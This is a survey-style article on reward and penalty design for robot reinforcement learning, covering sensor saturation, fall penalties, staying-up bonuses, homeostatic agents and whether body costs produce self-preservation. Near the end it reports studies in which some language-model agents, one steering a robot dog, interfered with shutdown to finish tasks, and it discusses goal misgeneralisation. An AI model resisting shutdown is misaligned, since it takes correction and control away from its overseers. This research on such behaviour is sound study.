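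A designer can also reward the right contact directly. *EgoCPT* (2026) trains two robot hands to follow a movement taken from a video. It rewards the policy for touching the object when the reference movement calls for contact, and penalizes excessive force. This reward is more precise than Lin and colleagues' bonus for touching anything.

### When the sensor stops at 50 newtons

A penalty computed from a sensor also depends on the sensor's range. Consider a robot that gains 0.01 in task reward for every newton it applies and loses 0.02 for every newton its sensor reads. The sensor saturates at 50 N, so the penalty can never exceed 1:

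| Force applied | Task gain | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 N | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 N | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 50 N | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 100 N | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 150 N | 1.50 | 1.00 | +0.50 |

With an unlimited sensor, each newton of force would reduce the robot's net reward by 0.01, so the best policy would be not to push. With the saturated sensor, not pushing is still best for a robot that can't exceed 100 N, but a stronger robot earns the most by pushing as hard as it can. Training is likely to end at zero force if the robot starts with a push below 50 N, and at its maximum force if it starts above 50 N, because small changes that increase the reward lead in those directions.

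Starting the penalty at 30 N would give the robot a reason to make contact, because a 30 N push would then earn 0.30, but a 150 N push would earn even more, at 1.10. The designer also has to stop rewarding extra force. If the task gain stopped rising at 30 N as well, 30 N would be the best choice and a 150 N push would earn −0.10. *HiFun* (2026) uses a limit of this kind in a reward for hand skills. It adds up the fingertip forces but counts each finger's force only up to a maximum taken from a human demonstration, so squeezing harder than that earns nothing more.

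No study appears to have directly tested how a penalty on a saturated force reading changes a robot's behaviour. The nearest examples limit force readings for other purposes. *Learning Visuotactile Estimation and Control for Non-prehensile Manipulation under Occlusions* (2024) limits each component of the measured force to 10 N in the observations of a policy that pushes objects, not in a penalty. Even coarse readings can be enough for some tasks. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 methods for robot hands, describes a hand that rotates objects without vision, using 16 sensors that register only whether there is contact.

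Lin and colleagues' penalty behaves like a saturated one, since the robot loses the same 0.2 for a collision at 500 N as for one at 50 N. Their simulation also discouraged violent pushing, because a gripper that pressed too hard on the table stuck there and could no longer move the block.

The problem is easiest to avoid in simulation, where the designer can compute the penalty from the true force and give the policy only the limited sensor reading. On a real robot, the designer may have only that reading. *OmniTacTune* (2026), which trains on real robots with touch sensors, subtracts a penalty and ends the episode when it detects excessive contact, so a robot that reaches the sensor's limit can't collect more reward by pushing harder.

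### Keeping a target in view

A camera also has a limited range, and a robot can learn to move so that its target stays in view. In *Learning coordinated badminton skills for legged manipulators*, Ma, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) trained an ANYmal robot with an arm to hit shuttlecocks that it tracked with an on-board camera. They rewarded one version for keeping the shuttlecock in view and penalized another for errors in estimating where the shuttlecock would be when the robot swung.

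In simulation, the two versions estimated the shuttlecock's position about equally well, and both did better near the edges of the court than a policy trained with perfect information. But the version rewarded for keeping the shuttlecock in view used more mechanical power. The other version tilted the robot upwards to follow the shuttlecock for longer (0.10 seconds longer in one example), then let it leave the view in order to swing. Losing sight of the shuttlecock mattered only to the extent that it made the estimate worse. The same approach might help with force sensors, by penalizing the damage or error that a saturated reading leads to rather than the reading itself.

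Sensors can also leave parts of the body uncovered. Huang and colleagues' penalty counted only forces on the fingertips, so it would not have penalized a blow with the palm. A policy could learn to push with parts that have no sensors, though none of these studies reports this. Ma and colleagues did see effort shift between parts of the body in response to penalties. With equal torque and acceleration penalties on every joint, their robot reached for nearby shuttlecocks by tilting its body and using its arm. When they reduced the penalties on the legs, the robot moved its legs more.

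### Motors at their limit

The real force can keep growing after a sensor saturates, but a saturated motor cannot produce more torque, whatever the policy commands. This limit matters most at high speed, because the faster a motor turns, the less torque it can produce from a given battery voltage.

Shin, Song and colleagues (2023) included this limit in the simulator when they trained KAIST Hound, a 45 kg quadruped, in *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion*. Whenever the policy commanded more torque than the motor could produce at its current speed, the simulator reduced the torque to the motor's maximum at that speed. The real robot then ran at up to 6.5 metres per second on a treadmill. A policy trained without the limit also reached 6.5 metres per second in simulation, but it reached only 4.5 on the real robot, which fell at 5.

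Shin and colleagues based their torque penalty on the torque that the simulator actually applied, so a command slightly beyond the motor's limit received the same penalty as one far beyond it, as in the sensor example. Their penalty on abrupt changes in the policy's output did distinguish the two, because the output usually has to change suddenly to produce an excessive command. They credit the combination of the motor limit and this smoothness penalty with steering the policy away from impossible commands, which became rarer than in training without the limit.

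The other penalties also grew with speed, and the robot followed fast commands less and less. Shin and colleagues responded by gradually raising the weight on velocity tracking during training. This robot was avoiding exertion rather than contact, but in both cases the penalty rose with the effort the task required.

### Ending an episode after a hard impact

Training can also discourage impacts by ending the episode. Chen and colleagues do this for the small humanoid that tended to halt in front of stepping stones, ending an episode if the body's acceleration exceeds 40 m/s², about four times that of gravity, or if anything presses on the torso with more than 1 N. The robot then loses its future reward, as it does when it falls. But if continuing would bring more penalties than rewards, the robot can learn to end the episode early.

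The humanoid also receives a penalty for foot accelerations above 30 m/s². The penalty for the excess continues over several time steps, shrinking as it fades. At fifty time steps a second, the total penalty for one hard landing is about 3.5 times the penalty at the first time step. Ordinary footsteps below the threshold carry no penalty, so this term does not discourage the robot from stepping.

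If every collision ended the episode, the policy would never learn what to do after one. Chen and colleagues therefore let a random 10% of the simulated robots continue after a collision, and choose a new group every 200 steps. These robots keep generating data about contact, whereas Huang and colleagues' agents stopped doing so once they had learned to avoid the block.

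## When do body costs make an agent end its episode early, or prolong it?

No reward or cost counts after an episode terminates, so a robot whose body costs outweigh the task reward at every step gets a higher return by falling over immediately. If every step brings a net gain, it gets a higher return by staying up, even if it makes no progress on the task.

### What carrying on is worth

Suppose a robot earns the same net reward r at every step. If it carries on forever, its return is

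r + γr + γ²r + … = r / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor of 0.99, this is 100 times r. A net cost of 0.5 per step therefore adds up to −50, whereas falling at once gives a return of about 0. A designer can reverse the comparison with a bonus for each step the robot stays up, or with a large enough penalty for falling:

| Net cost per step | Bonus per step | Fall penalty | Return for carrying on | Return for falling at once |
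|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | +50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 40 | −50 | −40 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 60 | −50 | −60 |

To deter falling, the penalty P has to exceed 50, however long the robot waits before it falls. Without a bonus, the return for falling after k steps is −50 + γᵏ(50 − P), and the second term shrinks toward zero as k grows. That term is a gain when P is below 50, so the robot does best to fall immediately, and a loss when P is above 50, so it does best never to fall.

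A bonus for every step can change which policy is best, because a robot that falls early collects it fewer times. Adding the same constant to every policy's total return would leave the ranking unchanged.

When an episode ends only because time runs out, Rudin and colleagues add an estimate of the return the robot would have earned by continuing. This raised the total reward by roughly 10% to 20% compared with treating a time-out like any other ending.

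### A pendulum with and without termination

Designers end episodes after a fall partly to save computing time. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes, explains that a simulated humanoid might otherwise walk well for ten seconds and then thrash on the ground, accumulating energy penalties. The rule also prevents some strange solutions. When Batra and colleagues removed it, their humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air.

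*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues, 2019) shows how termination affects a simple learning problem. A motor has to balance a pendulum upright, and each step costs the square of the pendulum's angle from upright plus the square of the torque. The policy applies a torque of θ times the angle. Because θ is the only adjustable number, the researchers could plot the average cost of every policy.

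Without termination, the best policy had θ at about −0.1, which pushes the pendulum back towards upright. A false optimum also lay near zero, where the motor does nothing and the pendulum hangs down. Hämäläinen and colleagues compare this to a humanoid lying on the ground, a behaviour that a designer can easily cause by penalising effort too heavily.

They then ended the episode whenever the pendulum tilted more than 2 radians, or about 115 degrees. This removed the false optimum in which the pendulum hangs, but created a new one at θ = 0.5. This policy pushes the pendulum away from upright, which ends the episode and stops the costs. It was only a local optimum, because balancing incurs little cost once the pendulum is upright.

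Adding a bonus for staying up removed the new optimum, as did replacing each cost with a positive reward that shrinks as the cost grows. Hämäläinen and colleagues recommend combining termination with positive rewards, because the designer then doesn't have to tune a bonus or a penalty. However, the positive rewards slowed learning in a related pendulum test.

### How large a fall penalty has to be

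A designer who knows the range of the rewards can calculate a sufficient penalty. Traue, Book and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Reinforcement Learning Environment Toolbox for Intelligent Electric Motor Control*, do this for programs that control a motor's speed or current. An episode ends if the motor exceeds a safety limit, and the reward at each step is minus the tracking error, scaled to lie between −1 and 0. The worst possible value of carrying on is therefore −1 at every step forever, so they offer a penalty of

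1 / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor of 0.99, this termination penalty is 100, so no policy can gain by breaking a limit to escape its tracking errors. Alternatively, the designer can add 1 to every reward so that none is negative, which makes the penalty unnecessary.

Removing the incentive to end the episode doesn't teach a controller to stay within its limits. Traue and colleagues trained a controller with positive rewards, and it exceeded its limits about as often at the end of training as at the beginning. They suggest that good control keeps the current close to its maximum, where random variation added to the commands during training can push it over.

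Walking robots have no such simple range of rewards, so designers usually choose a termination penalty by hand. *RuN* (2025), which trains the Unitree G1 humanoid, adds 1 for each step without a termination and subtracts 200 for a termination. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty alone makes ending the episode worse than continuing at a net loss of up to 2 per step.

An untrained policy could lose more than that. *RuN* also penalises abrupt changes in the commands, weighting the squared change by 0.04 and the squared change in that change by 0.06. If each joint's command varied at random with a standard deviation of 1, these two penalties would average 0.44 per joint per step. For seven joints, the total would be about 3.1 per step, which is more than the bonus and the fall penalty can offset without the task rewards. Falling early can therefore be better for an untrained policy, even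 if a trained one would earn far more by staying up.

The effective size of a penalty also depends on how the program scales the other terms. *Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling* (2026) subtracts 4 for a fall but multiplies its other weights by the step length of 0.02 seconds, so relative to those weights, its fall penalty is as large as *RuN*'s.

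Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues (2026), in *AGILE*, consider fixed penalties fragile because the penalty must be worse than continuing in every state where the robot might fall, and the value of continuing changes during training. A warning sign is average episode length dropping to almost nothing.

Their program instead estimates the return the robot would have earned by continuing, adds it to the final reward, and subtracts 5. Falling is therefore always worse than carrying on, whether the expected return is positive or negative. They compared this with a hand-tuned penalty on a Booster T1 humanoid learning to stand up, using five training runs per method. Fewer episodes ended badly under the new method, and the runs varied less. Its weakness is that errors in the estimated return feed back into training.

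### Standing still to collect the bonus

A per-step bonus for staying up favours a policy that stands still over one that walks and sometimes falls, but it doesn't change the ranking of two policies that never fall. Suppose walking earns 0.5 more per step than standing, but the robot has a 1% chance of falling at each step. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a bonus of 0.2, standing has a return of 20 and walking about 35. With a bonus of 1, standing has a return of 100 and walking about 75.

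The break-even bonus in this example is about 0.5. It would be about 5 if the robot fell only once in a thousand steps, so a skilled walker can receive a much larger bonus and still do best by walking. But a robot that stops walking early in training doesn't get the practice it needs to become skilled. A fall penalty creates the same problem. If standing earned nothing, a penalty above 50 would make standing better than walking with a 1% chance of falling. This may be why Chen and colleagues found their humanoid too timid to cross obstacles.

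*Learning to Locomote* (2020) tested bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated two-legged walker, and 1 worked best by a wide margin. The walker fell forward when the bonus was too small and stood still when it was too large.

The simulated four-legged robot Ant, a standard test for learning algorithms, has a similar bonus. In the version that *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) uses, the reward at each step is forward speed plus a bonus of 1, minus half the sum of the squared motor commands. Ant therefore earns 1 per step by standing with its motors off, while running all eight motors at full effort subtracts 4 from the reward.

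*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) compares two trained Ant policies that have the same average return but fail in different ways. One never ended an episode early, but from a few starting positions it stood upright and barely moved for the whole episode. The other got stuck less often but sometimes reared up too high, which ended the episode.

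A learning algorithm can also create a bonus the designer didn't intend. Soft actor-critic, a common alternative to PPO, adds a reward for varied actions to encourage exploration. In *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (2022), a two-legged robot trained this way did the splits and stayed there, because it could collect the exploration reward without risking the penalty of 100 for falling. Robots trained without this reward, or with its average set to zero, soon abandoned the behaviour.

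Staying-up bonuses remain common. *TAGA* (2026) gives a humanoid 3 per step, and *HuMBLE* (2026) adds a constant to discourage early endings and keep the total reward positive. The training libraries Isaac Lab and mjlab include ready-made functions for a staying-up bonus and for a fall penalty that ignores time-outs. An example in mjlab's documentation combines a bonus of 1 with a weight of 0.0001 on squared torque. With only those two terms, a robot with twelve joints would need more than 29 newton-metres in every joint before the torque penalty exceeded the bonus.

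### Rewards that cannot go below zero

Another solution is to replace any negative total reward with zero at each step. Falling then can't bring a higher return than carrying on, because the rewards for carrying on can't add up to less than zero. leggedgym-ex, a current library for training legged robots, has a setting for this that is on by default.

Once the reward for a step reaches zero, the cut-off removes any further penalty. If a robot earns 0.3 for the task, body penalties of 0.8 and 8 both leave it with zero, so training gives it no reason to prefer the smaller one. The robot can also gain by concentrating its penalties in one step. Suppose it earns 1 for the task at each of two steps. With a penalty of 0.8 at each step, its total is 0.4. With no penalty at the first step and a penalty of 5 at the second, its total would be −3 without the cut-off but is 1 with it. A violent jerk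 can therefore earn more than steady effort, although none of these sources reports a robot that learned to exploit this.

A fall penalty can disappear in the same way if the program subtracts it before setting negative totals to zero. The collapse-retreat program avoids this by limiting the total reward to between −50 and 50.

Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, avoid negative rewards without a cut-off. They train a simulated four-legged robot with an arm, and enforce its limits by treating violations as a chance of termination. The greater that chance, the less the step's reward counts. An ordinary energy penalty would therefore shrink just as the robot broke a limit, and breaking it could pay. Instead, they reward low power with

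exp(−power / μ)

where μ is a constant. This reward is 1 at zero power and approaches zero as power rises, so a violation can only reduce the return. The robot still earns more by using less power, although the difference becomes tiny at very high power. A motionless robot collects the full reward, so the term also acts as a staying-up bonus. The task reward was evidently large enough to prevent idling, because the trained robot placed its hand within 3.2 centimetres of the target on average.

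Researchers often choose a different solution for each task. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) subtracts 1 from the reward when the robot falls in one simulated task, keeps rewards from going below zero for the Unitree Go1, and gives Ant its bonus for staying up even on the step where it falls.

### A wish to survive or a positive average?

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tiny environments built to expose a bias towards long or short episodes. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in the first environment and −1 in the second. Adding 2 to every reward in the second would make it identical to the first, and the best policy would change from ending the episode as soon as possible to continuing until time runs out.

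The researchers used these environments to test algorithms that learn from demonstrations instead of a given reward. One of them, generative adversarial imitation learning, trains a network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's and uses its output as a reward. Two implementations prolonged episodes in both environments, matching the demonstrator in the first and doing worse than random choice in the second. A third implementation ended episodes early in both. The implementations differed in whether the learned reward tended to be positive or negative. An algorithm biased towards long episodes can therefore look skilled on a walking task just because longer episodes score better.

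Zhao and colleagues call agents that end their episodes at once "suicidal". A negative average reward is enough to produce this behaviour, while a positive average can produce an agent that avoids falling so that its episode continues. Neither behaviour requires the agent to represent its own survival, and a robot that learns to avoid falls in this way has not learned to resist being switched off.

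Frequent falls don't prove that falling increases an agent's reward, either. In Daneshmand and colleagues' tests, ordinary PPO on Ant fell about 37,600 times in 8 million steps because it hadn't learned to balance. Its final reward was positive, and it would have earned more by staying up. Before concluding that an agent ends or prolongs an episode to gain reward, a designer should compare the average reward per step with the reward for ending the episode.

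## Do body costs make robots preserve themselves?

A robot that "preserves itself" may be limiting wear on its body, giving up its task to protect its body, or acting to keep people from switching it off. Body costs often lead robots to limit wear and sometimes to give up a task to protect themselves. Acting to prevent shutdown requires conditions that are usually missing when a robot learns to walk or handle objects.

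### What evidence each claim needs

Comparing a robot's wear on the same task with and without a penalty is enough to show whether the penalty makes it limit wear. The heat penalty of Ségas and colleagues passes this test, since a loaded Go2 walked far longer with it than without it. That policy had no temperature input, so a robot can limit wear without responding to a threat.

The second claim needs evidence that a robot does the task while its body is safe but abandons it when its body is at risk, even though it could have carried on. Wan and colleagues' simulated A1 comes close. With the residual policy, it crossed stairs normally when its motors were cool but often drifted off course when they were hot. But this would support the claim only if the robot clearly drifted to limit heat, and not because hot motors made it clumsier.

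Resisting a person who wants to switch the robot off is much harder to learn. The policy must be able to detect a coming shutdown and to prevent or delay it, and its training must have favored doing so. A convincing experiment would meet these conditions and show more resistance in a policy trained with body costs than in one trained without them.

The walking A1 policy of Sabatini and colleagues falls well short of self-preservation. It has no camera, so a person reaching for the power switch would appear at most as a bump in its scan of the ground. Nobody switches the robot off in training, either. The nearest equivalent is a time-out, and Rudin and colleagues' correction for time-outs leaves a policy almost nothing to gain by delaying one.

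Overheat protection is different because a policy that reads its motor temperatures can detect an approaching shutdown and prevent it by using less torque. But this only limits wear and doesn't involve resisting a person.

### How a body cost changes the value of staying on

Suppose a robot sees a person approaching its power switch and has learned that it could walk away. If it earns a task reward of 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, it loses 100 units of return by being shut down. A body cost of 0.4 per step reduces that loss to 60. If the body cost exceeds 1 per step, the robot's return is higher if it is switched off.

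An ordinary body cost therefore weakens the incentive to avoid shutdown, which comes from the task reward. The main exception is when shutdown itself incurs a body cost. If the robot collapses when its power is cut, and training penalizes the impact, a policy could learn to avoid the person who cuts the power. It could also learn to sit down first, which would be harmless.

### Rewarding a return to the set point

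Some researchers go further and base the reward entirely on the state of the body. *Homeostasis* is the process by which living things keep internal variables, such as temperature and blood sugar, close to suitable values, called *set points*. In *homeostatic reinforcement learning*, an agent earns reward by moving its internal state closer to its set points.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed this as a theory of how animals learn. They define the *drive* D as a measure of how far the internal state is from its set points:

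D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current value of an internal variable, hᵢ* is its set point, and the sum runs over all the variables. The numbers n and m determine how steeply drive rises with distance. The reward for an action is the resulting fall in drive:

reward = D before − D after

For example, take n = 4 and m = 2, and suppose the only variable is energy, with a set point of 10. The drive is then the square of the distance from 10. A meal worth 2 units of energy has these effects:

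| Energy before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same meal is worth more to a hungrier agent, and overeating carries a penalty. Other needs also affect the reward. If the hungriest agent in the table is also 6 units short of water, its reward for the meal falls from 20 to about 11.5. The formula also favours caution. An agent with an energy level of 6 earns 12 from a guaranteed meal of 2 units, but only 8 on average from an even chance of 4 units or nothing.

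This reward is closely related to an ordinary body cost. Writing D for the drive before a step and D′ for the drive after it, we can split the reward into two parts:

D − D′ = (D − γD′) − (1 − γ)D′

The first part is potential-based shaping, with minus the drive as the potential, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The rest is a penalty on the drive at every step, so if episodes never end, the best policy is the one that keeps the discounted sum of future drives lowest, as Keramati and Gutkin proved. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) also point out the connection to reward shaping in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*. Without discounting, the penalty vanishes and only the first and last states matter, so an agent could stray dangerously far from its set point and still receive the same total reward, provided it came back.

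Even a reward based entirely on bodily stability doesn't automatically make an agent favour staying on. Under the formula, an agent that is switched off earns no more reward, and neither does an agent whose drive never changes again, so shutdown is worth exactly as much as keeping the current drive forever. An agent at its set point therefore loses nothing by being switched off, and it gains if its energy would otherwise run down. But a hungry agent about to eat loses the reward for the meal.

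### What homeostatic agents did in simulation

Keramati and Gutkin tested whether an agent would act before its body was disturbed. They modelled an experiment in which animals received a cue before each injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. After the cue, the simulated agent could start a warming response or do nothing. It learned to warm up in advance, which reduced the later drop in temperature. When the cue appeared without an injection, the warming response pushed its temperature above the set point, as happened in the animals.

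They also studied how an agent could avoid a fatal state without first experiencing it. The agent started 30 units from its set point, didn't know what its actions would do, and moved one unit closer or further away on each trial. In a million trials, it never strayed more than 40 units from the set point. Every step away lowered the value it assigned to repeating that step, so a long run of bad steps was unlikely. But among 100,000 such agents, the largest distance was 61 units. If a distance of 50 had been fatal, at least one of them would have died. This kind of learning also needs a body that deteriorates gradually, because an agent can't learn from a single fatal mistake.

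In *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021), Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues put an agent in a simulated two-dimensional world with several resources at fixed places. Its internal state drifted even when it did nothing, and it became tired from moving and from going without sleep. It began with no knowledge of its body or surroundings, and learned where the resources were and which one it needed.

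These agents regulate their bodies by responding to their current needs rather than repeating a fixed routine. But regulating the body was their entire task, so the experiments can't show an agent giving up another task to do it. These worlds also had no person who could switch the agent off.

### Would vulnerable bodies make robots adaptable and caring?

Some researchers think robots should have a stake in their own survival. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue that having a body that can be damaged and can permanently stop working would help an agent adapt to new situations and care about others.

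Christov-Moore and colleagues consider an agent that has to keep working to stay functional. They argue that because it can't foresee every threat over a long life, it does best to keep many options open. To do so, it needs an understanding of cause and effect that carries over to new situations, which a fixed habit would not. Other agents can expand or reduce its options, so helping them stay functional can be in its own interest. The researchers also suggest that an agent may come to treat reliable partners as part of itself.

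Some evidence on adaptability comes from an image classifier. In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits that also affected its learning rate, which sets how much the network changes after each example. At regular intervals, the network could accept or reject the effect of the digit it had just seen. Accepting a digit that it classified as 5 or more raised the learning rate, and accepting a lower one reduced it. The program tested both accepting and rejecting on recent images and kept whichever gave better accuracy.

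The researchers then kept swapping the labels of pairs of digits, so the network had to relearn them. With a swap every 100 images, an ordinary network with a constant learning rate fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network kept improving. When the labels never changed, the self-regulating network was slightly less accurate.

This is weak evidence for the benefits of vulnerability. The self-regulating network raised its learning rate when labels changed often, and a higher constant rate might have closed much of the gap. Man and colleagues didn't compare their method with standard algorithms that adjust learning rates, and they acknowledge that the network saw the same images repeatedly. The result also has little bearing on most walking robots, whose policies stop learning before deployment.

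The evidence on care is more direct and counts against part of the argument. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) simulated two agents, only one of which had access to food. At each step, this agent could eat or pass food to its partner. Each agent's energy was either high, with a drive of 0.05, or low, with a drive of 3.00. The episode ended for both agents if either one's energy stayed low for ten steps in a row.

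When the agent's reward depended only on its own drive, it rarely passed food, even if it could observe its partner's energy. It began to share only when the researchers added half of its partner's drive to its own. Passing food to a hungry partner then lowered the combined drive by about 1.47, while the agent's own 10% chance of going hungry added only 0.29 on average. An agent that could also observe its partner's energy learned to pass food mainly when its partner needed it.

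Self-interest wasn't enough here, even though a starving partner ended the episode for both agents. This is because, under the reward formula, an agent that eats at every step keeps its drive at the minimum and earns nothing more, so it loses no reward when the episode ends.

In another simulated world, either agent could run low on energy or suffer an accident, and then couldn't move until its partner fed it. Yoshida and Man (2024) report in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* that the agents still didn't help each other unless their drives were linked. Mutual dependence therefore wasn't enough to produce care, although the result might have been different if the reward had penalized the end of an episode.

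Christov-Moore and colleagues support their view by citing the work on linked drives, which does show that a homeostatic agent can learn to help. But the designers had to put the partner's needs into the agent's reward. The paper also cites a result in which an agent gave up some of its own freedom of movement to let a simulated pet move more, but this happened only when the designers included the pet's states among those the agent was trying to vary.

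Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable agent may accept correction more readily because it shares priorities with people. They describe no experiment that tests this. On the available evidence, giving a robot a reason to stay functional doesn't also give it a reason to care about anyone else.

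### Pain with and without memory

A robot that is to protect itself over a long working life faces another problem, which is that it can't find out how quickly its body wears without wearing it out. Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, studied whether a pain signal could help. (Nociception is the detection of damage to the body. The signal here is just a number, and Maass makes no claim that the agent suffers.)

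The main simulation models knee wear in people who lay floors. Each of 2,000 simulated workers starts at age 16 and can work until 65, choosing a mix of eight kinds of working day. The best-paid work involves the most kneeling and causes the most wear. Knees differ in how well they resist wear, and this resistance is hidden from the worker. A career ends when the worker can no longer produce half of a healthy worker's output.

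The pain signal rises with the load of an activity and with the wear already in the knee. The agent receives it only while doing that activity. Once a year, the agent chooses the best-paid mix of work whose expected pain stays below a ceiling, treating any activity it hasn't tried or has forgotten as painless. Unlike the body costs in earlier sections, which reduce a reward, pain in this experiment limits the agent's choices. The agent also follows a fixed rule rather than a trained policy.

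Maass ran a similar comparison on a simulated care robot that lifts patients until it loses its certification:

| Response | Age when floor work ends | Career output | Care robot's service life | Care robot's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feels nothing, works at full effort | 55.2 | 33.7 | 51.5 months | 36.9 |
| Pain without lasting memory | 56.2 | 34.3 | 323.3 months | 150.8 |
| Pain with memory | 59.6 | 36.1 | 289.2 months | 136.1 |
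| Spares its body from the first day | 61.5 | 34.4 | 167.5 months | 81.6 |

For the floor layer, memory accounted for most of the benefit. An agent without memory stopped the heavy work when it hurt, but once the pain ended, it judged the work painless again. It went back 6.6 times in an average career, while the agent with memory never did. Memory also helped the agent find gentler work. An agent in pain first moves to the best-paid activity it believes is painless, which may be nearly as harmful. In the simulation, this was laying carpet, which had a load of 75, compared with 90 for kneeling work. The agent must remember that both hurt before it can move on to something gentler.

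Sparing the knees from the first day gave the worker the longest career but less output than pain with memory, because the worker also avoided well-paid work that the knees could have withstood. This strategy requires knowing in advance which work is gentle, and Maass's agent doesn't know that.

The benefit was much smaller for trained policies. When Maass trained policies on many simulated knees, adding the pain signal and memory extended careers by 0.65 years and reduced output by 0.54. Even without the pain signal, those policies had learned a schedule that kept people working to about 59. Removing only the memory made no clear difference to how many people lost their work early. The large gain from memory therefore applies to an agent that starts without knowing which work is harmful, unlike a robot trained on thousands of simulated bodies.

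### When remembered pain helps and when it harms

Memory shortened the care robot's service life by 34 months. The robot reads a pain signal from each motor and has information on how much each activity loads each motor, so it can estimate the pain of activities it isn't doing and could find the gentlest one without memory. The pain signal alone raised the gentlest activity's share of the robot's working day from 5% to 24%, and memory raised it to 44%, which Maass describes as overprotection.

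A limit on dangerous work can also make memory harmful. When Maass capped how long each floor layer could kneel, pain with memory shortened careers by an average of one year, and 44% of workers lost time. Maass doesn't treat this as the main result, because the cap is based on how much real floor layers kneel, which may already reflect their efforts to protect themselves. The result may still be relevant to robots, since many work under limits set by their designers.

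Remembering what to avoid is most useful when the danger differs from one body to the next, and when avoiding it sacrifices little compared with the harm it prevents. Maass built a simulated fleet of machines to fit these conditions. Each machine has a hidden defect that makes one of eight kinds of work dangerous for it, and three incidents put it out of service permanently. Trained policies with both pain and memory lost 15% of their machines, compared with 55% without pain and 53% without memory.

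Avoidance also does more harm when the agent can't find out that it was mistaken. In Maass's trained policies, doing an activity without pain gradually offsets the memory of having been hurt by it, but only if the agent still does the activity sometimes. The robot hand stopped touching blocks, so it had no painless contact to correct its avoidance of gentle touch.

The fleet also provides the clearest evidence that a body cost can make a policy give up its task. Unlike the floor layer's fixed rule, these policies had a pain penalty in their training reward. Removing the penalty made no significant difference to how many machines they lost, because a machine that is out of service earns no reward, so the task alone already made protecting the body worthwhile.

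Maass then changed the simulation so that incidents still caused pain but never put a machine out of service, which meant that protection no longer helped with the task. Even so, after a first incident, policies with the pain penalty did 27% less of the harmful work than policies without it, and 18% less of the other kinds. The penalty had changed what training favoured, so the policies gave up useful work to avoid damage that had no other consequences. A designer who adds a penalty to protect a machine should check whether the task reward already does so. If it does, the penalty may be unnecessary, and it can make the machine too cautious once the danger has gone.

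### Evidence on resistance to shutdown

None of the experiments on body costs described so far tested whether a policy would stop a person from switching it off. The evidence of shutdown resistance comes from language models acting as agents. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) found in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* that some of the thirteen models they tested sometimes interfered with a shutdown to finish a task. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model steering a robot dog also resisted shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation.

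Unclear instructions may explain much of this. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines a similar situation, in which a model was told both to complete a task and to allow a shutdown that would interrupt it. When the instructions stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 trials, and two OpenAI models complied in all 500 trials each. The models still complied when the instructions warned that they would be wiped and replaced. They also allowed the shutdown under the original instructions if it came after the task was finished.

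These results make a general drive to survive less likely, at least in those models, but they don't rule out a mild preference for staying on. Schlatter and colleagues found that some models resisted shutdown even when explicitly told not to, and Google DeepMind found that the wording made a large difference. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post disagreed that ambiguity explains the behaviour, arguing that the models recognise that avoiding shutdown helps them finish a task and comply only when an explicit instruction outweighs that reasoning.

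Both explanations trace the resistance to an unfinished task, and neither involves protecting a body. The language models had not been trained on body costs. They also had access to text about the coming shutdown, and general training had given them information about how a shutdown would affect their task. A walking policy that receives joint positions and outputs joint targets has none of this information. If a language model directs a robot that uses such a policy, any resistance to shutdown is more likely to come from the language model than from the torque penalties used to train the robot's gait.

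## How can designers tell what a cost has taught a policy?

Good results in training do not show what a policy is pursuing. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a policy stays competent in new circumstances but pursues something that was only correlated with the intended goal in training, which could be low torque or cool motors. To find out what a policy is pursuing, a designer can examine the reward term by term, retrain the robot with a different penalty, and test it in situations where keeping the motors cool and doing the task require different actions.

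### Goals that merely accompanied success

Langosco and colleagues first demonstrated goal misgeneralisation in experiments in 2022. In one, the agent in the video game CoinRun trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the coin was moved, the agent still ran to the end of each level. Another agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in its training favoured colour over shape.

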